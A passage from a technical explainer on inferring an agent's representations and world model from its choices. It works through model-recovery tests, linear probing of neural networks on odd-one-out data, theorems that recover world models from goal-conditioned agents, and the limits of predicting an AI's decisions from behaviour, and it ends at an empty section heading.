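The argument for simplicity is convincing if the aim is to summarise behaviour as economically as possible, but less so if the analyst wants to know which features an agent uses. In that case, a win for the simpler candidate shows only that the record did not require the extra feature. For example, the colour candidate describes the choices of the agent that weighs colour and shape equally, and does so well when only one trial in ten is a conflict trial. In a new environment where every trial is a conflict trial, that candidate would predict that the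 agent picks the red object about 78% of the time, but the agent would actually pick it 50% of the time.

More informative data can solve this problem. With 500 trials in the same proportions, including 50 conflict trials on which the agent picks the red square 25 times, the mixture's log-likelihood would be about 9.8 units higher than either simpler candidate's. BIC requires an improvement of only 3.1, so it would select the mixture. An analyst who wants to rule out a feature should therefore simulate agents that use it weakly to find out how many trials the procedure needs to detect it.

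When two candidates predict the same behaviour in every situation, more data cannot tell them apart, so an analyst who prefers the simpler one must assume that the agent is simple. A small number of parameters in the analyst's formula is poor evidence for this assumption, because training a neural network does not minimise that number, and a rule that is easy for a network to learn may be awkward to express in human terms. For example, the maze agents that seemed to prefer a colour or a shape may have been looking for their goal in the green channel of the image.

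### Success is a best case

Wilson and Collins warn that even successful recovery only shows how well the method works in the best case, because the simulated agent follows one of the candidate models exactly and a real agent almost certainly does not. They simulated agents that learned the values of two slot machines but were also biased towards one side. A model without the bias gave much poorer estimates of the learning rate and β than a model that included it. The bias was of no interest in itself, but when the model had no parameter for it, its effect on the agents' choices distorted the other estimates.

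*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* found that, for neural networks, recovery can be unreliable even when the right model is in the set. A standard recovery test also does not cover agents outside the set. In the colour-or-shape example, the 94% success rate applies only to agents that use colour or shape. The analyst never simulated an agent that chooses by side, so the confusion matrix does not show that the method can select the colour model for the left-preferring agent from the previous section.

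## Recovery tests with neural networks as the candidates

The candidates in the previous section had only a few parameters each. Many researchers instead use whole neural networks. They take a pretrained network, treat one of its layers as a hypothesis about the agent's representation, and measure how well that layer predicts the agent's choices. Avitan and Golan's *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tests whether this method identifies the network that produced the behaviour. The paper is about models of human vision, so in its simulations each network takes the place of a person.

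### The odd-one-out task

On each trial of the odd-one-out task, a person sees three photographs and picks the one least like the other two. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 photographs of objects. The photograph shown with a given pair varies from trial to trial, so the choices show how similar people find the two objects in many contexts.

To predict a choice, a candidate needs a similarity for every pair of images. Put the network's activations into a matrix X, with one row for each image and one column for each of the layer's p units. The similarity matrix S = XXᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of rows. The odd one out is the image that does not belong to the most similar pair, and a softmax turns this into probabilities:

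p(a is odd) ∝ exp(S(b,c)/T)

The formulas for b and c have the same form, and the three probabilities must add up to 1. T is a temperature, the inverse of the β used earlier, so a higher T means noisier choices.

Suppose the images show a red circle, a red square and a blue circle. Network A has a colour unit, which outputs 2 for red and −2 for blue, and a shape unit, which outputs 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The dot product is 3 for the two red objects, −3 for the two circles and −5 for the remaining pair. The blue circle is therefore the most likely odd one out, with a probability of 0.67 if T is 5.

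### Fitting a linear map

Networks trained for other purposes predict human choices rather poorly in this raw form. Researchers therefore let each network remix its features through a p × p matrix W, which changes the similarity matrix to

S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

Linear probing fits the matrix W to the choices by maximising the likelihood. For a layer with 1,024 units, W has more than a million entries. Avitan and Golan added a penalty that pulls W towards a multiple of the identity matrix, so a strong penalty leaves the network's own geometry intact.

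This flexibility can make two different candidates indistinguishable. Suppose network B has the same two units as network A, but its colour unit outputs 1 or −1 and its shape unit outputs 2 or −2. Without W, network B groups the two circles together and picks the red square as the odd one out. But halving network A's colour values and doubling its shape values gives network B's values, so once the analyst has fitted W for both, the two networks make the same predictions on every trial.

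Real networks differ in more than the strength of their features, but W is still very flexible. If a network's activations for a set of images are linearly independent, some W can produce any pattern of similarities among those images that a set of vectors could have. Each fit used only about 990 images, and 17 of the 20 networks in the study had at least 1,024 units, so in principle most of the candidates could match any such pattern on the images used for fitting. Only their predictions for other images could then distinguish them, so Avitan and Golan scored every network on images it had not been fitted to.

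Even with this precaution, no network was clearly best at predicting the real human data. The two most accurate networks predicted 59.6% and 59.3% of choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. One was OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to match images with captions, and the other was a vision transformer trained to classify images.

### How often the right network won

Avitan and Golan's recovery test had five steps:

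1. Fit a W for each network to 4.5 million human choices, so that its predictions resemble human behaviour.
2. Set each network's temperature so that its simulated choices are as variable as people's.
3. Pick one network as the source, and use it to simulate one choice for each of a new set of random triplets.
4. Fit all 20 networks to the simulated choices from scratch, including the source.
5. Score each network on new images. Recovery succeeds if the source has the highest accuracy.

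The second step matters because noise limits how much we can learn from any record. In a separate part of the THINGS project, about 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets. A person's answer matched the most common answer among the others 67.8% of the time. Researchers call this figure a noise ceiling because it estimates the best accuracy a model could reach. Avitan and Golan tuned every source network to this ceiling.

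The simulations covered 18 dataset sizes, from 50 to 4.2 million training choices. There were 600 simulations at each size, with each of the 20 networks serving as the source once for each of 30 random sets of triplets. Random guessing would identify the source 5% of the time.

| What the method had to identify | Training choices | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One of 20 networks | Thousands | Under 20% |
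| One of 20 networks | About 100,000 | Under 50% |
| One of 20 networks | 4.2 million | Under 80% |
| One of 30 networks | 4.2 million | About 70% |
| Training objective (three types) | 4.2 million | 73.7% |
| Architecture (two types) | 4.2 million | 70.3% |

The results for training objective and architecture come from the simulations with 30 networks. The method found the exact network about 70% of the time and the right architecture, such as convolutional, 70.3% of the time. Most of the wrong networks it picked therefore also had the wrong architecture.

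The method repeatedly and wrongly attributed other networks' choices to CLIP ResNet-50. That network also ranked first on the human data, and this result is weaker evidence than it would be for a network that rarely gets false credit. Removing CLIP ResNet-50 would not have solved the problem, because four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second, on average, at predicting their own choices.

### Why the wrong network wins

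Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan made W the same size for every network. They were testing whether the earlier results could be explained by networks with more units having a larger W, which would let them fit any data better. They reduced every network to its 500 principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, so every W had 500 × 500 entries.

They next looked for properties of the networks that predicted the margin by which the source beat or lost to each rival. The clearest predictor was how much fitting W to the human data had changed a network's geometry, measured as 1 minus the correlation between the network's distances before and after fitting. This change ranged from 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 to 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Networks whose geometry had changed a lot were poor at predicting other networks' choices, and were also more likely to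 lose to a rival at predicting their own.

The test's design may explain this. A source network whose geometry changed a lot during fitting must learn the same large change again from the simulated choices, while the penalty pulls it back towards its original geometry. A rival that was similar to people from the outset has less to learn. Fitting the source networks to the same human choices had also made them more alike. The correlations between their geometries were typically 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting and much higher afterwards.

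The other property was the source's effective dimensionality after fitting. This is a measure of how many directions its activations really use:

ED = (λ₁ + … + λ_p)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_p²)

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. Two components with equal variance give an ED of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. Sources with a high ED were harder to recover, probably because the fit has to estimate more directions from the same noisy choices. EfficientNet B7, one of the networks that the method most often failed to recover, had the highest ED in the set, 218, and had also moved a long way.

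The evidence that movement affects recovery is stronger than the evidence that dimensionality does. When Avitan and Golan measured dimensionality differently, it no longer predicted recovery, but movement still did. In that second analysis, sources with more units were also harder to recover, so layer size may matter after all. An analysis with ten predictors and only 20 networks cannot separate these influences very precisely.

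### Predictive accuracy against recovery

The obvious remedy is to restrict W. A diagonal W can strengthen or weaken each unit but cannot mix them, and a W with only 30 columns compresses the layer into 30 mixtures. Averaging the accuracies that Avitan and Golan report for their 20 networks on the human choices gives the following figures:

| Form of W | Entries for 1,024 units | Mean accuracy | Gap between best and worst network |
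|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.2% | 16.8 points |
| Diagonal | 1,024 | 49.4% | 15.9 points |
| 30 columns | 30,720 | 55.7% | 8.2 points |
| Full | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 8.9 points |

More flexible fitting makes the candidates more accurate but also more alike. When Avitan and Golan repeated the recovery test with different restrictions on W, predictive accuracy rose as W became more flexible, but the method identified the source less often. An analyst who chooses the form of W by accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose one that is bad at identifying the agent's representation. The full matrix looks particularly hard to justify, since it has 34 times as many entries as the 30-column version and predicts human choices no better on average.

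But forbidding W is safe only if the agent chooses according to the layer's own geometry. In these tests, the source always had the same restriction as the candidates. If an agent's later layers amplify some features and suppress others, a method that allows no reweighting could reject the right network because its raw similarities don't match the agent's choices. Avitan and Golan suggest intermediate options, such as readouts that prevent features from cancelling one another, and also suggest using images chosen so that the candidates' predictions differ.

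### Earlier and later tests on activations

These errors can also arise without noise in the choices. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, had already run a similar test on the activations themselves, without noise. Neuroscientists often rank networks by how well they predict recordings from animals' brains. To test this method, the researchers replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew and compared how well six candidate architectures predicted its activations. In all but one case, the correct candidate was a copy of the same architecture trained from a different random seed.

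Linear regression, which fits a map much as linear probing does, ranked the correct architecture first for most layers but not for several others. For some layers of ResNet18, CORnet-S scored highest. CORnet-S is recurrent, so an analyst would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 contained feedback connections. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares patterns of similarity directly without fitting a map, ranked the correct architecture first every time, although some other architectures scored nearly as high.

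Later work supports the idea that stricter similarity measures discriminate better between networks. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 vision networks from several families. For each measure, they calculated d′, the difference between average similarity within families and between families, divided by the typical spread. It was 3.95 for a direct comparison of geometry, 3.03 when they allowed one network to be rotated to match the other, and 2.02 when they allowed any linear map. The test assumes that networks from the same family should resemble one another, which the researchers acknowledge is an intuition.

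*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports the same pattern and raises another possibility, that the information a linear formula can extract really is more consistent across families. This would fit Roeder and colleagues' theorem about representations that match up to a linear map. Linear probing cannot distinguish such representations, which is a drawback if the analyst wants to know the agent's representational geometry.

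According to *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), two models can get similar average scores while accounting for different parts of the data. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) instead measures which dimensions of the brain's responses a network reproduces. On that measure, trained networks scored 0.83 and networks with random weights 0.59.

### What changes when the agent is an AI system

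An analyst can ask an AI agent the same question many times, or sometimes read its probabilities directly, so the data need not be as noisy as human data. Avitan and Golan did not rerun their simulations without noise, so the effect of removing it can only be inferred.

Repetition would remove most of the randomness in individual answers. If an agent picks its preferred image with probability 0.678 and the other two equally often, its preferred image will be the most frequent answer in 15 repeats about 98% of the time. Probabilities are better still. Under the softmax rule above,

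ln[p(a is odd) / p(b is odd)] = [S(b,c) − S(a,c)] / T

so every triplet gives two exact differences between similarities. By linking triplets that share a pair of images, an analyst could work out the similarity of every pair, up to an overall scale and an added constant. For 1,854 images, this would take about 860,000 queries. An agent that always gives its top answer reveals less, because each answer shows only which pair is most similar and not by how much. Some randomness in the answers is therefore useful to an analyst who can repeat the question.

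With exact probabilities, high effective dimensionality should matter much less, because the fit no longer has to estimate many directions from noisy choices. Large movements of the geometry should also matter less, since the analyst can relax the penalty on W. If there are also many more images than units, fitting the source network will generally recover its own W and give perfect predictions for new images. A rival could then match those predictions only if some linear map of its features gave the same similarities.

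Several causes of failure would remain:

- If a layer has more units than there are images, the data leave part of W undetermined however precise they are. An analyst with query access can at least show the agent more images.
- Networks that are linear transformations of one another stay indistinguishable as long as W is unrestricted.
- The agent may not compare images by dot products or choose by softmax. Repeating a question does not average out a systematic habit, such as favouring the first option.
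- The analyst will seldom have an exact copy of the agent. In Avitan and Golan's simulations, the source competed with its original weights, whereas in most of Han and colleagues' tests the correct candidate came from a separate training run, and linear regression made mistakes even without noise.

Some AI agents may still be easier to identify than these simulations suggest. The source networks were all fitted to the same human judgments, which made their choices similar. Agents trained for different purposes could disagree more often.

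Two studies of AI systems indicate how much of a representation such choices can reveal, although neither is a recovery test. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, generated 20 million noise-free odd-one-out choices from the image classifier VGG-16. They then fitted a new set of dimensions to the choices, without using the network's activations. The 70 dimensions they obtained captured 84% of the variation in similarity between images. This is close to a best case, because the researchers calculated each choice directly from the dot products in one layer, whereas an agent's words or actions depend on further processing of its representation.

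Researchers have put similar questions to language models. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports 35,000 three-way similarity judgments from each model about 128 concepts. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) went further and compared eight models' answers with their own hidden states. In one task, a model saw a noun and 16 other words and had to choose the two most closely related to it. The researchers repeated this until they had paired each of 5,000 nouns with every other, then used the model's choices to calculate how similar the nouns were.

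These similarities had an average correlation of 0.43 with those in the model's hidden states. When the models instead produced their own associations for each noun, the correlation was only 0.18. But the average of the other seven models' hidden states had a correlation of 0.74 with a given model's hidden states. Together, that average and two standard measures of word similarity explained 0.57 of the variance in a model's hidden states, and adding the model's own choices raised this by only about 0.02.

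Most of what the choices revealed about a model's geometry was therefore common to all eight. An analyst might estimate a closed model's internal similarities between common nouns better by examining several open models than by questioning the closed one. That would reveal little about how the closed model differs from the others, which the analyst needs to know to tell them apart. The test could be improved, because each model judged each pairing of a noun with another word only once, and the correlations are averages over all its layers.

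## Inferring an agent's model of its environment from its choices

Besides finding out which properties of its input an agent uses, an analyst may also want to know what the agent has learned about the consequences of its actions. In reinforcement learning, a world model is a set of estimated transition probabilities, which give the probability of every possible next state for each state of the environment and each action.

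An agent's choices are ambiguous if the analyst doesn't know its goal. An agent that takes a long detour may want something along the way, or it may expect the direct route to fail. Setting the agent's goal removes the first possibility, provided the agent pursues that goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to derive a world model from a policy and a goal. By comparison, planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model.

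### Agents that accept goals

The theorem concerns goal-conditioned agents, whose policies take a goal and the history as inputs. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain place, taking a certain action there and getting a certain result. The number of sub-goals is the goal depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

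The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its failure rate is δ, then for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy could achieve. For example, if the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time. An analyst who doesn't know the environment can't calculate the best possible success rate, but can still put an upper limit on δ. An agent that achieves a goal 70% of the time has a failure rate of at most 0.3 on that goal, because no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time.

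The theorem also requires a fairly simple environment, with a finite number of states, some route from every state to every other, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent must see the full state and always act the same way in the same situation.

### How a switch in choice reveals a probability

Suppose that pushing a stuck door opens it with an unknown probability P, and that the door closes again afterwards. The analyst gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

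- Press the green button, then push the door on ten separate visits and have it open at most k times.
- Press the red button, then push the door on ten separate visits and have it open more than k times.

The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is to pick the more probable alternative. Its first action shows which one it has picked. If P is 0.3, the probabilities are as follows:

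| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

An optimal agent switches from red to green at k = 3, the median number of openings in ten pushes. The analyst therefore estimates P as 3/10, or 0.3. Only the first action matters, so the agent never has to push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model.

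The analyst's estimate is less precise when the agent is less competent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick an alternative that is only half as probable as the other. It could therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

### The error bound

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result. The button adds one more, so a goal with 25 pushes has a depth of 51. If P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.10. If δ = 0.5, it is √(0.5/25) = 0.14. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would still give a bound of 0.10 if the analyst could use goals of depth 501. For any failure rate below 1, the analyst can make the estimate as precise as they like by using long enough goals.

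The probabilities of rare events are harder to infer from an agent's choices. If P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error bound is 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent at goals of this depth without having learned how often such events happen. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly suggests that agents may need accurate models only of the transitions that decide whether a task succeeds.

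If every goal must be achieved in a single step, the agent's choices put no limits on any individual transition probability. Suppose the agent wants a door to open immediately and can either push or kick it. If it pushes, pushing must be at least as likely to work as kicking, but both might work 1% of the time, or both 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds for all one-step goals, because an environment in which every action has the same effects is compatible with any set of choices. The either-or goals above reveal the size of a probability because they require the agent to compare different numbers of successes for the same action.

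### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. The mean errors in the recovered probabilities included:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
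| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them, but the method still worked. As agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error fell at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case.

But the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training and answered every query by planning with those estimates. Raising the depth from 100 to 600 made almost no difference, probably because the method had already recovered the agent's estimates by depth 100 and the remaining error was in the estimates themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on an agent trained without an explicit world model, although the theorem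 covers such agents if they are competent enough.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions for recovering the environment's dynamics from such an agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the total future reward each action will bring. An analyst who sees only choices doesn't have these values, and some agents never learn them.

### Random policies and partial observability

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

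For an agent that sometimes acts at random, the analyst looks for the value of k at which the more probable first action changes from red to green. If the agent returns only sampled actions, the analyst has to repeat each query. The failure rate must now be below 0.5, because an agent that always chose a button by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best policy, and its choices would contain no information about the door. The error bound is also looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.10 for P = 0.5, 25 pushes and δ = 0.

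Surprisingly, this looser bound is unchanged under partial observability, even for an agent that can't tell any two states apart. Cifuentes explains that an agent can achieve these goals by wandering at random, since it will eventually reach the door and push it the required number of times. Only the first decision, between red and green, requires any knowledge, and for that the agent needs to know P but not where it is.

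This result depends on two features of the set-up. First, the analyst states the goals in terms of the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition probabilities. Second, the agent faces no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that adding one might make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

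The same paper shows that much simpler goals are enough. The either-or goal with 25 pushes covers every possible sequence of openings and failures, about 34 million. Cifuentes instead offers the agent two specific sequences, much as Richens and colleagues did in their experiment. For example, the agent might choose between the door opening on the next push and the door staying shut for the next s pushes. If P is 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to a single opening, but prefers a single opening to four failures in a row (probability 0.24). These two choices show that P is between 0.276 and 0.318. For agents that don't act at random, the error with these goals shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

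### The dynamics a policy encodes and the model an agent uses

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of a competent agent contains enough information to reconstruct the true dynamics of its environment. They explicitly say that they did not aim to reveal what the agent believes. Their theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with a world model, or that any model it does use looks like the reconstructed one.

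In the door example, the agent's network only has to output "red" or "green". The analyst infers the probability 0.3 by comparing the outputs for different values of k, so no single activation needs to encode it. Richens and colleagues point out that a network's activations must encode a world model if its policy does, because the policy is a function of the activations. This does not determine how the activations encode the model, just as behaviour did not determine the hidden states of the observationally equivalent networks.

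The same calculation recovers something like the agent's own model under a different assumption. Suppose the door really opens with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't switch to green until k = 6. At k = 5 it has preferred an alternative with a 5% chance of success to one with a 95% chance. So the agent isn't competent, and the method's estimate of 0.6 is wrong for the door. But if the analyst assumes that the agent chooses well according to its own model, the estimate is evidence that the agent expects the door to open about 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues show that the theorem carries over to this case with the same error bound. However, the analyst has to assume from the start that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it.

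Both versions can miss things the agent has learned. An agent with an accurate world model but poor planning would fail at many goals, and its choices might not reveal the model. An analyst with access to the network's activations might still find it.

### Inverse rational control

Another way to study an agent's model is through its mistakes. Inverse rational control assumes that an agent acts nearly optimally for the task as it understands it, and looks for the misunderstanding that best explains its behaviour. The blind-spot method described earlier is similar, but it looks for properties that the agent fails to perceive rather than false assumptions about how the world works.

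*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) applied the idea to tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. The agent has to keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world, and update it after every observation. The analyst knows the structure of the task and sees what the agent observes and does, but doesn't know the task parameters the agent assumes, the rewards and penalties it attaches to outcomes and actions, or its belief at each moment. The fitting procedure starts from a guess at the parameters, rewards and penalties, and calculates which beliefs the agent would probably have held. It then adjusts the guess to make the observed choices more probable, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

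A test of the method used a simulated animal looking for food in two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and a coloured light on each box gave an unreliable clue to whether food was there. The animal had false assumptions about both the food and the lights. For example, food appeared in one box with probability 0.15 per time step, but the animal assumed 0.20. From 5,000 time steps of behaviour, the method recovered the animal's assumptions and costs fairly accurately. A new agent simulated with the recovered values also behaved much like the original, with similar proportions of each action and similar waits between attempts to open a box.

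The remaining errors show why it is hard to infer beliefs and preferences together. An animal that rarely opens a box may think that food is scarce, or it may find opening the box too much effort. In the fitted model, a higher estimate of the effort of pressing the button that opened the box partly offset optimistic assumptions about the food. The same kind of trade-off between parameters can make parameter recovery inaccurate. It doesn't arise in the door example, because the analyst chooses the agent's goal.

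*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extended the approach to tasks with continuous states and actions. The researchers trained agents to act optimally under many assumptions, then looked for the assumptions that best explained a target agent's behaviour. They again tested the method on a simulated agent whose internal model they knew, and confirmed that it worked.

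These tests are best cases, because the simulated agents belonged to the family of models the researchers fitted. Wu and colleagues point out that the family can include mistakes about the structure of a task, such as a superstition that food in one box makes food in the other more likely, but the method can find such a mistake only if the analyst has included it. Richens and colleagues' method doesn't require such a family, but it does require an agent that will accept a long list of peculiar goals. Inverse rational control can work from a record of ordinary behaviour, as long as the record includes what the agent observed.

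### Two internal models with the same record

Knowing how an agent expects its current environment to behave is not always enough to predict what it will do in a new one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) illustrate this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Patients have blood pressure at level 0 or 1, and they also differ in ways that nobody observes. There are five equally common types of patient.

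The analyst wants to know which treatment the AI would choose for patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The table shows two internal models the AI might have. T0 and T1 are the two treatments, and a 1 in the last six columns means the treatment succeeds.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | T0, no drug | T1, no drug | Model A: T0 with drug | Model A: T1 with drug | Model B: T0 with drug | Model B: T1 with drug |
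|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the second drug, both models give the same results for every type of patient, and an AI with either model would choose T1. With the drug, an AI with Model A would still choose T1, but an AI with Model B would choose T0. The models differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is normally at level 0. Nobody has seen how these patients respond to treatment at level 1, so the record doesn't constrain what the AI expects. The second drug is like a conflict trial in the colour-or-shape example, because it separates things that had always occurred together.

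### When an analyst can rule out a decision

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the record is enough to rule out a decision. They assume that the AI maximises its expected utility according to some causal model, and that the analyst can observe that utility, which here is the treatment's success. They also assume that the AI is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the analyst observed it.

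In the medical example, the AI must expect each treatment to keep working for the patients who were already at level 1 and responded to it. For patients who were at level 0, it might expect anything from complete failure to complete success. If the AI has no other information about the patient, the analyst can rule out T0 when

P(level 1 and T1 succeeds) > P(level 1 and T0 succeeds) + P(level 0)

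The left side is the lowest success rate the AI could expect from T1, and the right side is the highest it could expect from T0. For the patients in the table, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the analyst can't rule out T0. The analyst can't rule out T1 either, because T0 might succeed only 20% of the time while T1 always succeeds.

The condition is easier to meet when the new situation is common in the record. Suppose 90% of patients had been at level 1, and that T1 worked for 80% of them and T0 for 50%. The AI would expect T1 to succeed at least 72% of the time and T0 at most 55% of the time, so it would not choose T0. Bellot and colleagues' general formula adjusts these limits for any other information the AI has about the patient. They also prove that whenever the condition fails, there are two internal models that fit all the observations but lead to opposite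 choices. More data of the same kind can't show which choice the AI would make, but observing it in other environments can help.

The analyst also has to know what has changed. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure is different, no record of its behaviour can rule out any decision. The same is true if the AI pursues its own goal and the analyst knows nothing about how that goal relates to the measured outcome. Relaxing other assumptions has less effect. Allowing the AI's beliefs to differ slightly from the observed probabilities widened the limits in the medical example only a little.

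### Perceived fairness and harm

An analyst might also want to know whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair, according to the AI's model, if the person's expected outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, such as a different gender.

Behaviour puts almost no limits on this comparison. If a decision has an expected utility of 0.7 for people in one group, on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI might believe that the same people would have got anything from 0 to 1 in the other group. The difference could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so the analyst can never show that the AI regards its decision as unfair, or that it regards it as close to fair. The researchers show that behaviour does impose some limits under a different definition, direct discrimination,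 which compares outcomes when the group changes and the person's other characteristics stay fixed.

The paper's theorem also limits how much harm a grounded AI can believe it causes, although the introduction groups harm with fairness as something that an observer can't infer from behaviour. Under the paper's definition, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off under a default decision. Suppose a default treatment succeeds for 90% of patients and the AI's treatment for 60%. A grounded AI must believe that its choice harms at least 30% of patients, because at least that many would have recovered only under the default. It can't believe that its choice harms more than 40%, because its treatment fails for only 40%. If the default succeeded for 40% instead, the AI could believe that its choice harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients, depending on how much overlap it thinks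 there is between the patients each treatment helps.

### Why the two theorems are compatible

Richens and colleagues prove that a competent agent's choices determine a world model, while Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour doesn't always determine an agent's world model or its future choices. These results don't conflict, because they concern different data and different kinds of world model.

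| | Richens and colleagues | Bellot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst observes | The agent's first action for each of many goals | Decisions, circumstances and outcomes in known environments |
| Assumption about the agent | It achieves goals up to depth n with a failure rate of at most δ | It maximises expected utility, and its model is accurate in the known environments |
| What the analyst wants to know | Transition probabilities in the same environment | The agent's choice after part of the environment has changed |
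| Result | An estimate with a limited error | A condition for ruling out a decision |

For the medical AI, the transition probabilities are the chances of each combination of blood pressure and outcome after each treatment. Model A and Model B agree on all of them, so an analyst who recovered them perfectly by setting the AI goals would still not know which model it had. Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI is grounded, which in effect gives the analyst these probabilities, and then ask what remains uncertain.

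If the AI could prescribe the second drug itself, giving that drug together with T0 would be one of its actions, with a success rate of 0.2 under Model A and 0.8 under Model B. The analyst could then set goals that involved this action, and a competent AI's choices would reveal which figure was right.

Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in its environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables, such as blood pressure and another symptom, causes the other. It needs to know this to adapt when someone intervenes on one of them. An earlier theorem (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of such interventions must have learned a causal model. An analyst who wants to predict an agent's behaviour under intervention therefore learns more from watching it in altered environments than from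 giving it more goals in the original one.

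## When the agent's representation is not among the candidates

A model comparison can rank only the candidates that the analyst supplied. Wilson and Collins point out in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* that there are infinitely many others. The supplied candidates make up the hypothesis space, which is misspecified if none of them matches the agent. Some mismatch is unavoidable and often harmless. It is a problem when it changes the answer to the analyst's question, for example by making an agent appear to use a feature that it ignores.

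### An agent that chooses by size

Suppose the objects in the colour-or-shape example also differ in size, and the agent ignores colour and shape and picks the larger object with probability 0.8. The analyst hasn't thought of size and compares only the colour and shape candidates, using conflict trials between a red square and a blue circle. The red square happens to be the larger object on 80% of these trials, so the agent picks the red square with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

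The colour candidate will almost certainly win. The agent picks red more often than blue in about 81% of experiments after ten trials, and in more than 99.9% after 100 trials. The table shows the log-likelihoods for a typical record, with β fitted separately for each candidate and constrained to be non-negative.

| Candidate | Best-fitting β | Log-likelihood, 100 trials | Log-likelihood, 1,000 trials |
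|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.75 | −62.7 | −627 |
| Shape | 0 | −69.3 | −693 |
| Size (not supplied) | 1.39 | −50.0 | −500 |

Colour leads shape by 6.6 units after 100 trials (odds of about 750 to 1) and by 66 units after 1,000. More data therefore makes the wrong answer look more certain. As the record grows, the fitting procedure selects the candidate whose predictions are closest to the agent's behaviour, even if none is very close.

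In these fits, only the noise level suggests that the agent's representation is not among the candidates. The agent follows size with a β of 1.39, but the colour candidate needs a β of 0.75 to account for how often the agent picked blue. An analyst who knew how consistent the agent was would notice the difference, but to anyone else the agent would look just like a rather noisy colour-user, which would also pick red on 68% of trials.

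The mistake leads to wrong predictions when the environment changes. If the red object is now always the smaller one, the colour candidate still predicts that the agent will pick it 68% of the time, but the agent will pick it only 20% of the time.

### The two-step task

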